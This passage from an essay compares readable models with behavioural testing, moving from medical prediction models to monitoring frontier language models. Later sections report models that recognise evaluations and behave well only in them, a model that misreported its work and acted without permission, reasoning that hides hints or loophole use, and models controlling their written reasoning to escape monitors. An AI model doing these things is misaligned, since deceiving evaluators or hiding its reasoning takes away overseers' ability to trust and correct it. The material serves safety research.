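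*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a model of this kind, built to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The software fitted a curve to each of the model's 46 inputs, then searched all 1,035 pairs for combinations that explained the remaining errors. It kept ten pairs, which a reader can view as heat maps.

A developer reads the model by going through its curves. The curve for age is −0.27 up to age 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. A body temperature above 41.5°C adds about 1. The model adds these values to a starting value of roughly −2.2 and converts the total, s, to a probability by p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). If every other curve contributes zero, the predicted probability is about 8% at age 50, 10% at 70 and 14% at 86. A temperature above 41.5°C raises the last figure to about 30%.

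| Patient | Total | Predicted risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| Age also contributes zero | −2.20 | 10% |
| Aged 86 | −2.20 + 0.35 = −1.85 | 14% |
| Aged 86, temperature above 41.5°C | −1.85 + 1.00 = −0.85 | 30% |

These curves are the model's actual calculation, so there is no separate explanation that could misrepresent it. A developer edits the model by redrawing a curve or setting it to zero. The fitting procedure centres every curve to average zero over the training patients, so removing one does not raise or lower predictions overall.

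Reading the curves can also expose faults in the data. The curve for heart rate was oddly flat between 40 and 120, and the researchers found that no patient had a recorded value in that range. Hospitals had apparently entered every normal heart rate as zero.

### The asthma rule

The pneumonia data came from an American project in the mid-1990s that aimed to predict patients' risk before admission, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models the researchers tried. On one dataset, a network reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple linear method.

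The team was also testing a system that learned readable rules, one of which was that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But using the pattern to decide who could stay at home would have denied asthma patients the care that kept them alive.

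A model with this fault would have scored better on held-out patients from the same hospitals, because those patients had received intensive care too. Suppose, with made-up figures, that 5 of every 100 asthma patients die with intensive care and 20 would die without it. One model predicts a 5% risk for each patient and another predicts 20%. A common way to score predictions is the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted risk and y is 1 if the patient died and 0 if they survived. A lower score is better.

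- Predicting 5%: 0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05² = 0.0475
- Predicting 20%: 0.05 × 0.80² + 0.95 × 0.20² = 0.0700

The dangerous model wins. It would win at another hospital as well, if doctors there treated asthma the same way.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have fixed it, for instance by removing asthma from the inputs, but they could not tell what else needed fixing. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received extra care and so looked safe. The team therefore chose logistic regression, where they could correct the asthma error by changing a single number.

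Two decades later, the additive model learned the asthma pattern again, and its developers could see it in the curve. They also saw that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, which the original project had missed, and they suspected the same cause. The model's AUC was 0.858, against 0.843 for logistic regression. The old neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, so the additive model lost little or no predictive performance compared with them.

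The case supports Rudin well, but someone still had to know enough medicine to recognize that the curve was strange. The data couldn't show what the curve should be instead, because they recorded how asthma patients fared with intensive care. Whether the curve is a fault depends on how the model is used. Caruana (2022) noted that the unedited model is a good one for health insurers, who want to predict what happens to patients under normal treatment. The case also suggests a use for readable models that isn't part of Rudin's argument. Developers who plan to release a neural network can first train a readable model on the same data to see what patterns the network is likely to pick up.

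### The cost in accuracy

Opaque models for tabular data have improved much since Rudin wrote. *TabAbax* (2026) includes a November 2026 leaderboard of 99 methods on 51 datasets. In its best configuration, the explainable boosting machine, a modern version of Caruana's additive model, won 45% of its comparisons with other methods, while the leading opaque model won 95%. On average, the best method for each dataset had an error about 21% lower than the additive model's.

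An average over many datasets doesn't show how models compare on a particular one, though. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ten models identified people who had had a heart attack, using survey answers from 442,067 Americans. In the main comparison, the explainable boosting machine, a readable model, had an AUC of 0.843, and the best opaque model had 0.844. The explainable boosting machine scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while the best opaque model took 19 minutes.

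Additive models should do worst where the outcome depends on many inputs acting together, which *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) identifies as their main weakness. A developer can't know in advance whether a dataset has this property, so the only way to find out how much accuracy is lost by using an additive model is to train a less readable model too and compare them.

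One compromise is to make only part of an opaque model readable. In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) replaced the last layer of such models so that each prediction is a weighted average of known outcomes in the training data. Accuracy on 55 datasets was on par with existing models. A user can see which training cases influenced a prediction, but an opaque network still determines which cases resemble the new one.

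### Readable inputs that mislead

A perfectly readable model can still use misleading inputs. Many published models for the heart-attack task report an AUC near 0.89. Bin Tareaf and colleagues traced much of that score to two survey questions, about earlier heart disease diagnoses and chest scans. The answers are often consequences of a heart attack, so they are useless for finding undiagnosed people. Removing the two questions lowered the AUC of every model, readable or opaque, by about 0.05, which is fifty times the difference between the additive model and the best opaque one.

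In the same study, the additive model detected 89% of men's heart attacks but only 75% of women's at the chosen threshold. Deleting every term that involved sex cut the average gap from 12.8 percentage points to 4.3. Some gap remained because other inputs partly stood in for sex. Adjusting the starting value separately for men and women brought the gap down to 1.0. Setting separate thresholds for men and women, which works on any model, did about as well. The researchers could see where the gap came from because the model was readable, but this did not give them a better repair.

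An additive model can also be too large to check. Caruana and colleagues also built one to predict which patients would soon return to hospital, and it had 4,456 terms, too many for anyone to search for another fault like the asthma rule. They instead sorted the terms by their effect on one patient. This explains a single prediction well but gives little help in finding a fault that affects a rare group.

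### Concepts and checkpoints in larger models

Images and text have no ready-made columns such as "age", so a readable model needs another way to get meaningful inputs. Concept bottleneck models have a network estimate them:

x → c = φ(x) → y = ψ(c)

In a concept bottleneck model for knee X-rays, a network estimates the concepts and a simple function turns them into a grade. Training penalises errors in both the grade and the concepts, with a weight that sets how much the concept errors count. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) reported accuracy competitive with ordinary networks on 36,369 knee X-rays and 11,788 photographs of birds. Experts can also correct the concepts, as in the earlier knee arthritis example.

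The weakness is φ, which remains opaque. A network could estimate "opacity in the left lung" partly from the hospital's marker, and the label would not reveal the shortcut. Researchers call this concept leakage. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. A reader who relied on such a label would misunderstand the model, even though its arithmetic would be exact.

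Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, built a concept bottleneck into Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters and a library of more than 33,000 concepts. The score for each possible output token y is a sum,

ℓ(y) = Σ φ_c(y) + ρ(y)

where φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c and ρ(y) is whatever the concepts leave unexplained. Developers can turn a concept up or down without retraining. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In smaller experiments, the cost of adding concepts stayed small and did not grow with scale. The bottleneck comes after the main network, however, and Madsen and colleagues say plainly that they don't claim the whole model is understandable.

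Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, argues that a system that acts in several steps needs more than a single layer of concepts, because one layer can't show which step went wrong. Yang proposes "generative interpretability", in which a model passes through several checkpoints before producing an output. People must be able to understand each checkpoint without extra tools, and the rest of the computation must depend on it, so that changing the checkpoint changes the result. In Yang's example, a model handles a customer's refund request, and the refund amount is a checkpoint that the company can inspect and correct before the model pays.

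The parts between checkpoints stay opaque on purpose. Yang argues that making everything readable would stop networks from overlapping their concepts, which would drastically cut the number they can store. As a result, a company could stop a wrong refund without learning why the model chose it. The proposal also lacks a general working system. Such a system would need a vocabulary of symbols covering everything a language model can discuss, and Yang cites Cyc, a project that began in the 1980s, as evidence that people can't write one by hand.

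In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to build a language model whose internal connections people could read. They forced most of its weights to zero during training, so that each neuron had only a few connections, and could then trace how the model did simple tasks. Sparser models were easier to read but less capable. The researchers struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Barez and colleagues report that this was still a problem in late 2026, and that training also needed much more computing power than usual.

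No directly readable model yet performs as well as a frontier language model. Rudin's proposed ban would not apply to frontier models, since it covers only tasks where an equally good readable model exists.

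## The case for testing over explaining

For many tasks, then, the only models that perform well enough to use are opaque. Supporters of interpretability would try to explain these models. Others, including philosophers and medical researchers, would put that effort into measuring how well the models perform in realistic conditions, and use the results to decide whether anyone may rely on them.

### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

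Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it relieved pain. They have used lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used these cases to argue against requiring medical AI to be explainable.

London thinks people expect experts to explain their decisions because people are thinking of fields like structural engineering. An engineer knows which properties of the site and materials matter to a bridge and can calculate how a design will behave under load. Medicine has far less causal knowledge. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and half of those that reach the final phase of trials before approval fail there.

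Plausible theories have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible because they thought this would make cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that they were wrong. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and retinol to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because those taking the supplements developed lung cancer and died more often than the comparison group.

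London concludes from this that where causal knowledge is patchy, good evidence that something works matters more than an explanation of why it works. Doctors' judgement is often opaque too. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for a patient's age and other illnesses may not be able to say what the adjustment is based on, whereas a developer can at least measure a model's accuracy and improve it. Choosing a less accurate model because it is simpler therefore puts patients at risk for an uncertain benefit. Suppose 1,000 people in a screening programme have a disease. If an opaque model detects 90% of them and a readable one detects 87%, the readable model misses 30 more people.

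This argument has most force where opaque models have a clear lead, which they did not have in the heart-attack study.

London also doubts that doctors gain much from knowing which associations a model uses. In one model, a negative cocaine test in a patient's record raised the patient's predicted risk of returning to hospital. Nobody could tell from this why such patients came back or what would help them. People who can read a model's associations may mistake them for causes and act on them.

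London sees the asthma rule as the result of using a model for the wrong decision, and would limit each model to the decisions it has been tested for. That is sensible, but testing whether asthma patients could stay at home would have required seeing how they fared there. The pneumonia team learned of the danger by reading the rule, before any patient took that risk.

London mainly argues against requiring a medical system to justify its decisions to doctors and patients, or to be simple enough for them to follow. The comparison with medicines is a much weaker argument against explaining a whole model to find its faults before release, because aspirin is the same molecule in every hospital, while an X-ray model's inputs change with the scanner and the metal token. London does want developers to test models in varied settings, and a developer who knows about the token has a better idea of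 which settings to choose.

### A cause is not a justification

The philosopher Maya Krishnan goes further and denies that the opacity of AI models is a problem in itself. Pedeferri's *Against Interpretability* (2021) summarises her 2020 paper of the same name. Krishnan first objects that the term "interpretability" is unclear. People usually call a model interpretable if they can understand it, but they may mean that they understand its prediction, the process that produced the prediction, or the reasons that would justify it.

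Krishnan then argues that a causal account of a prediction doesn't justify it. If someone asks a friend why they gave an answer, describing the friend's firing neurons doesn't answer the question. In the same way, tracing how an input activated a pathway through a network doesn't show that the output was reasonable.

Finally, Krishnan argues that people want interpretability because they want AI to be fair, respect privacy and deserve trust. If other methods can achieve those goals, Krishnan sees no reason to insist on interpretability.

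The distinction between causes and justifications matters most for explanations given to a patient, a doctor or a refused loan applicant, who want to know whether a decision was reasonable. It matters little to a developer looking for a fault, who wants the causal account that Krishnan finds unhelpful. Similarly, a neurologist treating seizures may need a description of firing neurons that would be a poor answer to a friend. A developer also doesn't have to define "interpretable" to show that pasting a token onto an X-ray raises the predicted risk.

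Krishnan's point about goals does apply to developers. It leaves them with the practical question of whether explaining a model uncovers more faults than the same effort spent on testing it. Pedeferri notes that Krishnan doesn't claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning interpretability.

### The doctor with one patient

The best-known medical version of the argument is narrower. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, dispute that explanations will win health workers' trust and show them how a system reached its decision. They describe ways current methods can fail for individual patients. Until better methods exist, they recommend rigorous validation as a more direct route to the same goals and advise against requiring models in clinical use to be explainable.

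Their argument assumes that a doctor needs an explanation that is right for the individual patient. Suppose a heatmap highlights the left lung on an X-ray. The model may have responded to an opacity there, or to a chest tube that crosses the same area, and the heatmap looks the same either way. A doctor who sees an opacity may assume the model detected it too. Validation is more useful to the doctor because it measures how often the system is right about similar patients.

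A developer can work with less reliable explanations than a doctor can. Imagine a method that correctly identifies the cue a model used on 70% of images and highlights something arbitrary on the rest. A doctor with one patient has a 30% chance of getting a wrong explanation and can't tell if it is wrong. If a developer runs the method on 1,000 images, and the network relies on the hospital's token, the method will highlight the token about 700 times. The developer can then cover the token and measure what changes. This works only if the method's errors are scattered, because a method that always missed a certain kind of cue would mislead the developer too.

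*Beware explanations from AI in health care* applies similar doubts to regulation. Many AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared use models that nobody can read. For now, a rule requiring explanations of these models would require post hoc explanations, which the article warns against. Rudin also distrusts post hoc explanations, but concludes that developers should build readable models instead.

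How much a doctor needs explanations from an AI may depend on who makes the final decision. A later review of the arguments, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, found a compelling case against opaque systems that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

### What testers would do instead

As an alternative, London wants to limit the decisions for which people may use a model, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. The developer would first have to check that the data suit the decision.

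The developer then tests the model on several datasets that reflect the variety of real hospitals. This kind of test, called external validation, exposed the pneumonia network's faults in Indiana. London also wants developers to look for the conditions under which a model becomes inaccurate, so that users know when not to rely on it.

Next, researchers run a prospective trial, trying the model on new patients and comparing it with standard care. They measure patients' health outcomes, since a model can score well on old records without helping anyone. Where doctors perform the same task, researchers should measure the doctors' accuracy too. After release, the hospital keeps checking the model, because patients and treatments change.

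Testers also need to check groups of patients separately, because an overall score can hide a serious failure:

overall accuracy = Σ (share of patients in group g) × (accuracy in group g)

Suppose a model is right for 60% of a group that makes up 2% of patients, and for 95% of everyone else. Its overall accuracy is 0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.95, or 94.3%. The small group's results lower overall accuracy by less than one percentage point, but testing that group separately reveals the failure without any explanation of the model.

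In the heart-attack study, separate results for men and women revealed the gap in detection, and setting separate thresholds reduced it about as well as editing the readable model did. This favours testing, but someone still has to choose which groups to compare. Ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 combinations, and many of them will include too few patients for a reliable result.

### Conditions nobody thought to test

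Tests cover only the conditions that testers foresee or happen to meet, and the choice of groups is one example of this general weakness. A trial helps because it takes patients as they come, but a rare condition may never appear in it. Monitoring after release can catch a fault that the trial missed, but the fault may have harmed someone by then.

Language models make the problem worse. Amodei points out that users can trick a model into giving forbidden answers in a huge number of ways, known as jailbreaks, and that developers can discover these only by trying them. He hopes that looking inside models might let developers block all jailbreaks systematically. Orgad and colleagues think tests of behaviour can never fully establish alignment, because it concerns what a model is really aiming at.

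Testers can reply that they don't have to think of every attack themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which other AI models wrote the jailbreaks. Half the prompts in each fixed test came from an attacking model that had produced none of Astra's training data, so Astra could not have done well on them just by learning that attacker's patterns. OpenAI also tested whether instructions hidden in outside material, such as a web page, could divert Astra from its task. Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23%.

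That is a big improvement, and it came from training and testing against attacks. But attackers can try many times. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts would be

1 − 0.9979¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 88%

Evaluation awareness is a harder problem, and here the comparison with medicines breaks down completely. Aspirin has the same chemistry whether or not anyone is running a trial, but a language model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model recognises a share a of its tests and always behaves well in them, but otherwise misbehaves at a rate r. The test will then show a rate of

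(1 − a) × r

If r is 10% and the model recognises 90% of the tests, the developer measures 1%. If it recognises all of them, the developer measures zero, however high r is.

OpenAI acknowledges the problem. Six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, it added to the system card that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". According to Transformer, a publication about AI, OpenAI also admits in the card that it would probably not catch the model covertly underperforming in tests. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports still more signs of evaluation awareness.

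Developers can make tests harder to recognise by basing them on real work. In an OpenAI simulation using more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also monitors the model after release whenever it uses tools, but this monitoring relies partly on the model's written reasoning. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit alignment beyond reading what a model writes, and interpretability is one candidate.

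### The model OpenAI held back

A prominent example in the case for testing came in September 2026, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the model did too poorly in alignment tests to meet OpenAI's requirements. It was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe.

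Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which the original newspaper report did not name. OpenAI later confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it was holding back models like GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

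OpenAI stopped the release before it knew what had gone wrong. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it still planned to investigate the cause of the decline. This is strong support for the view that a developer can make a sound safety decision from measured behaviour alone. Evaluation awareness does little to weaken the example, because a model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. A bad result from such a model is still bad news. (The effect can also run the other way, as in OpenAI's comparison of tests with real use.)

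On the public evidence, tests of behaviour stopped the release. Press accounts of the decision don't mention interpretability. Since GPT-5.6, OpenAI has used classifiers that read a model's activations, but describes them as a way to detect people using its models for cyberattacks. The press hasn't named the two evaluations, so outsiders can't rule out that researchers also examined the model's internals.

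OpenAI could not learn from those tests what to repair. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that the company launched a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17. According to the system card passages that thezvi quotes, the new model was about level with GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of inaccurate reporting, and the scores alone can't show whether the two problems have the same cause.

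## Does an explanation describe what the model really does?

To repair a model like the one OpenAI held back in September, a developer has to know why it failed. An unfaithful explanation, one that doesn't describe what the model really does, would lead to the wrong repair. An explanation can look sensible and still be unfaithful, and there is usually no known correct answer to check it against, because a developer who already knew what the model computes wouldn't need an explanation. Researchers therefore test explanations indirectly, by scrambling the model to see whether the explanation changes, altering the supposed cause to see whether the output changes, or comparing the results of different methods.

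### Scrambling the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested saliency maps, heatmaps meant to show which pixels mattered most to an image classifier. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output. This destroyed what the network had learned, so a map that depended on that learning should have changed.

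Plain gradient maps, which show how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel, passed the test. Two popular methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, failed it, because their maps hardly changed when the researchers scrambled the network's higher layers. Those maps traced the outline of the object, and an edge detector draws similar outlines without using a trained network. A developer who saw the outline of a bird could easily conclude that the network had recognised the bird.

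The team also trained networks on pictures of handwritten digits with shuffled labels. These networks could only memorise their training pictures, yet some methods still produced maps that traced the digits.

These checks can expose a method that ignores the model, but passing them is weak evidence that a method is faithful, and they can't show which of the passing methods is most faithful. A method that drew random noise would pass, since the noise would be different each time. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, confirmed that uninformative maps can score well. They also found that strong signals from the lower layers tend to stay strong when the layers above are scrambled, so even a faithful map may change only partly.

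### Altering the supposed cause

A more direct test is to change the supposed cause, such as the marker on an X-ray, but the altered input may be unlike anything in the training data. If a grey square over the marker lowers the predicted risk, the network may have been relying on the marker, or it may respond strangely to grey squares. Swapping in another hospital's marker is a better test because the result still looks like a real X-ray.

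LIME and SHAP both explain a model using its outputs on altered copies of an input. These copies often look unlike real records, so the model's behaviour on them may not match its behaviour on real people. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that someone could exploit this weakness to hide a model's bias. One of their classifiers classified real defendants by race alone, but the explanations often ranked an irrelevant feature first. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) later developed a way to detect and counter this kind of deception in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*.

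Developers examining their own models have no reason to deceive themselves with misleading explanations. A regulator who relies on a seller's explanations could be misled, and would do better to run the tests independently.

### Comparing methods

Agreement between methods can also count as evidence, particularly for sparse autoencoders, whose patterns have no correct labels to check against. One language model usually writes the labels and another grades them, so both may make the same mistake. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that collects three labels for each pattern from separate explainers (language models prompted to write labels) and scores them with three measures. A person then inspects selected cases, and software extends those judgements to the rest. Three experts tried the tool on 16,384 patterns.

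The tool also helps separate bad labels from bad patterns. Suppose a pattern responds to misspellings such as "freind" and "recieve". An explainer might describe the subject of the passages instead, and the developer would then need a better label. If the pattern responds to passages with nothing in common, no label will help, and the developer has to retrain the autoencoder or discard the pattern.

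Kim and colleagues warn that explainers may agree because they share biases. Suppose each of three explainers is wrong about 20% of patterns. All three are wrong on 0.8% of patterns (0.2³) if their errors are independent, but on 20% if they always make the same errors. In the second case, their agreement adds no evidence beyond what one explainer provides. Agreement is therefore better evidence when the methods work in different ways.

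### Reasoning that leaves out the reason

A language model's written reasoning is easier to test, because researchers can add something to the prompt that may change the answer, then check whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, and faithful reasoning would have mentioned the hint.

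After correcting for random switches, the researchers found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Claude's unfaithful reasoning was on average longer than its faithful reasoning, so brevity can't explain the omissions. They also trained models on tasks with a loophole in the scoring. The models learned to use the loophole more than 99% of the time, but in most tasks they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

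These hints were simple enough for a model to use without writing anything down. On a task with many steps, a model may have to write out intermediate results to reach the answer, which makes it harder to leave out its real reasoning. Many researchers therefore still expected written reasoning to expose complicated misbehaviour.

That expectation looks weaker after 2026. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, proposed tests in which a second model, the monitor, reads a model's reasoning and answers questions about what it did. Monitorability is how well the monitor can do this. (It differs slightly from faithfulness, since reasoning can leave out some causes and still reveal what a monitor needs to know.) The monitor may have to judge whether a hint changed the answer, which steps the model took, or whether the model cheated on a coding task. The score is in essence

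(share of real cases caught) × (share of innocent cases cleared)

A monitor that flags everything catches every real case but clears no innocent ones, so it scores zero.

When OpenAI ran these tests on GPT-6 Astra, monitors given only its reasoning did worse than they had with GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra writes shorter reasoning and more often writes almost none. On several tests, the difference mostly disappeared when OpenAI compared long reasoning from both models.

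In two tests, Astra's explanations did not describe what it really did. When health questions came with a patient's opinion, the opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Chen and colleagues found the same failure in 2025. However, Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion's influence more often than Sol's did. Astra's wording could also mislead the monitor. In a coding test, it often described a way around the rules as ordinary tidying of the code, while Sol was more open about bypassing them.

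### Reasoning that models no longer write down

Models can also do more than they used to without writing any reasoning. Ward, Gould and Woodruff's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures this by how long people need for tasks that a model gets right half the time with no written reasoning. That time was about three minutes for GPT-5.5, after doubling roughly every year since 2019. OpenAI reports that tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest a roughly tenfold increase with Astra. At the earlier rate, that increase would take more than three years. OpenAI got similar results when it switched off Astra's reasoning, a setting it does not plan to offer.

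When Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities, it noted that Claude Mythos 5.2 is better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi notes that the model is also better at acting covertly, though Anthropic doesn't think the improvement is enough to overturn its argument that the risk is low.

Another concern is that models may be able to control what they write while reasoning, and so could keep incriminating thoughts out of the text. In March 2026, OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. Six months later, it found that Astra was significantly better at controlling its reasoning. In one test, telling Astra about the monitor was enough to make it write disproportionately less, and it occasionally escaped detection as a result. Anthropic described Claude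 Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable models it had tested at controlling their reasoning.

A model's output may not match its written reasoning, even when that reasoning reveals its intentions. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* describes a test in which researchers had Claude models continue work that already included small acts of sabotage against research. When Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its outputs were much more likely to conflict with its written reasoning than those of other Claude models.

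OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that a model became better at reasoning without writing when it predicted text better before later training, and when its design was changed in certain ways. Reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful outputs) and training on text written by other models could increase a model's control over what it wrote. These two abilities are imperfect measures of monitorability, but OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. *Astra is hard to monitor* had earlier criticised OpenAI for overlooking a possible cause, which is that Astra's training data may include many examples of AI companies reading their models' reasoning.

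Written reasoning is still worth reading. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that saw it did substantially better than monitors that saw only a model's actions. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning a task required inside unrelated text. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says this may limit evasion largely to tasks that need little reasoning, but Astra can do more of these tasks than its predecessors could. Finding a plan to cheat in a model's reasoning is strong evidence of a fault, but finding nothing suspicious is weaker evidence of safety than it was a year earlier.

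### Turning activations into text

Activations may offer another source of evidence, but they are hard to read directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to turn them into ordinary text. The method assumes that if an activation can be rebuilt from a description alone, the description must contain much of the activation's information.

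A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. The verbaliser turns an activation into a description, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from the description. Both begin as copies of the model under study. They process one activation as follows:

1. Researchers run the original model on a text and record its activations h at one token and one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the network. They scale h to a length of 1.
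2. They insert h into the verbaliser's prompt in place of a word, along with an instruction to describe it. The verbaliser writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one that produced h, reads z and outputs its estimate ĥ. It never sees h or the original text.

Training minimises the reconstruction loss, which is the average squared distance between the real and rebuilt activations:

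L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns by regression, adjusting its weights to bring ĥ closer to h. Reinforcement learning makes the verbaliser more likely to produce descriptions that lead to a smaller error, and a penalty limits how far its writing drifts from where it started.

The raw loss is hard to interpret, so the researchers report the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

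Here h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the average every time, and 1 means it is perfect. For example, if guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50, or 0.70. The trained NLAs reached FVEs of between 0.6 and 0.8.

Two copies of a model can't reliably learn this from scratch, because the verbaliser has never been given an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. To give them a warm start, the researchers cut off passages of text at random points and had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, list what a language model would need to be "thinking about" to predict the next words. The verbaliser then learned to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. This typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to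 0.4 before the main training.

The warm start makes the descriptions readable but also builds in Claude Opus 4.5's guesses about how a language model thinks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. Their descriptions kept the original summaries' style of short paragraphs under topic headings throughout training.

### Right subject, wrong details

NLA descriptions often contain invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that the text did not mention. For a prompt that was the first line of a rhyme about a carrot, another description included a line of verse that was not in the prompt.

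Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model extract the claims in many descriptions and check them against the original text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names, quotations and other specifics. False claims were usually still related to the subject. Claims that also appeared in the descriptions of nearby tokens were more likely to be true.

The reconstruction loss suggests why themes are more reliable. If an activation mainly represents "Korean royal history", naming the wrong king may still lead the reconstructor to roughly the right place, but writing about football would not. The researchers tested this by deleting claims one at a time and measuring how much the reconstruction worsened:

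change = ‖h − ĥ without the claim‖² − ‖h − ĥ‖²

On average, deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction most. Deleting a false claim on the right subject did more damage than deleting an unrelated one, so a false claim can still help with reconstruction. The results varied too much from case to case for anyone to tell from them whether a particular claim was true.

Researchers can check these claims against the original text, but no text can settle the claims that matter most for safety, such as a claim that the model suspects a test. The team therefore made test prompts more realistic, which should lower a model's suspicion. Across eleven sets of tests, the descriptions mentioned testing less often or equally often, although several of the differences were within the noise. This is some evidence that the descriptions track suspicion, but they don't measure how strong it is. If they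 flag suspicion in 20% of transcripts, that doesn't mean the model thinks there is a 20% chance that it is in a test.

### Checking for a hidden code

The verbaliser and reconstructor train together, so they could develop a private code. Suppose the verbaliser wrote "autumn" whenever an activation represented a medical question. The reconstructor could learn what "autumn" meant and rebuild the activation well, but a human reader would wrongly conclude that the activation was about autumn.

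Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. These changes should have broken any code that depended on exact words or their order, but the FVE fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Compressing a description to two or three sentences lowered the FVE much more, though it also removed real information. The team found little evidence of a code, but thinks one would probably emerge with enough training.

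### Editing the description to change the output

To test whether the model used what a description reported, the researchers edited the description and checked whether the model's behaviour changed to match.

They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It completed the rhyme with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The NLA's description at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme in advance. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference:

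Δ = (rebuilt from the edited description) − (rebuilt from the original description)

They then added this difference to the model's activations at the end of the first line:

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

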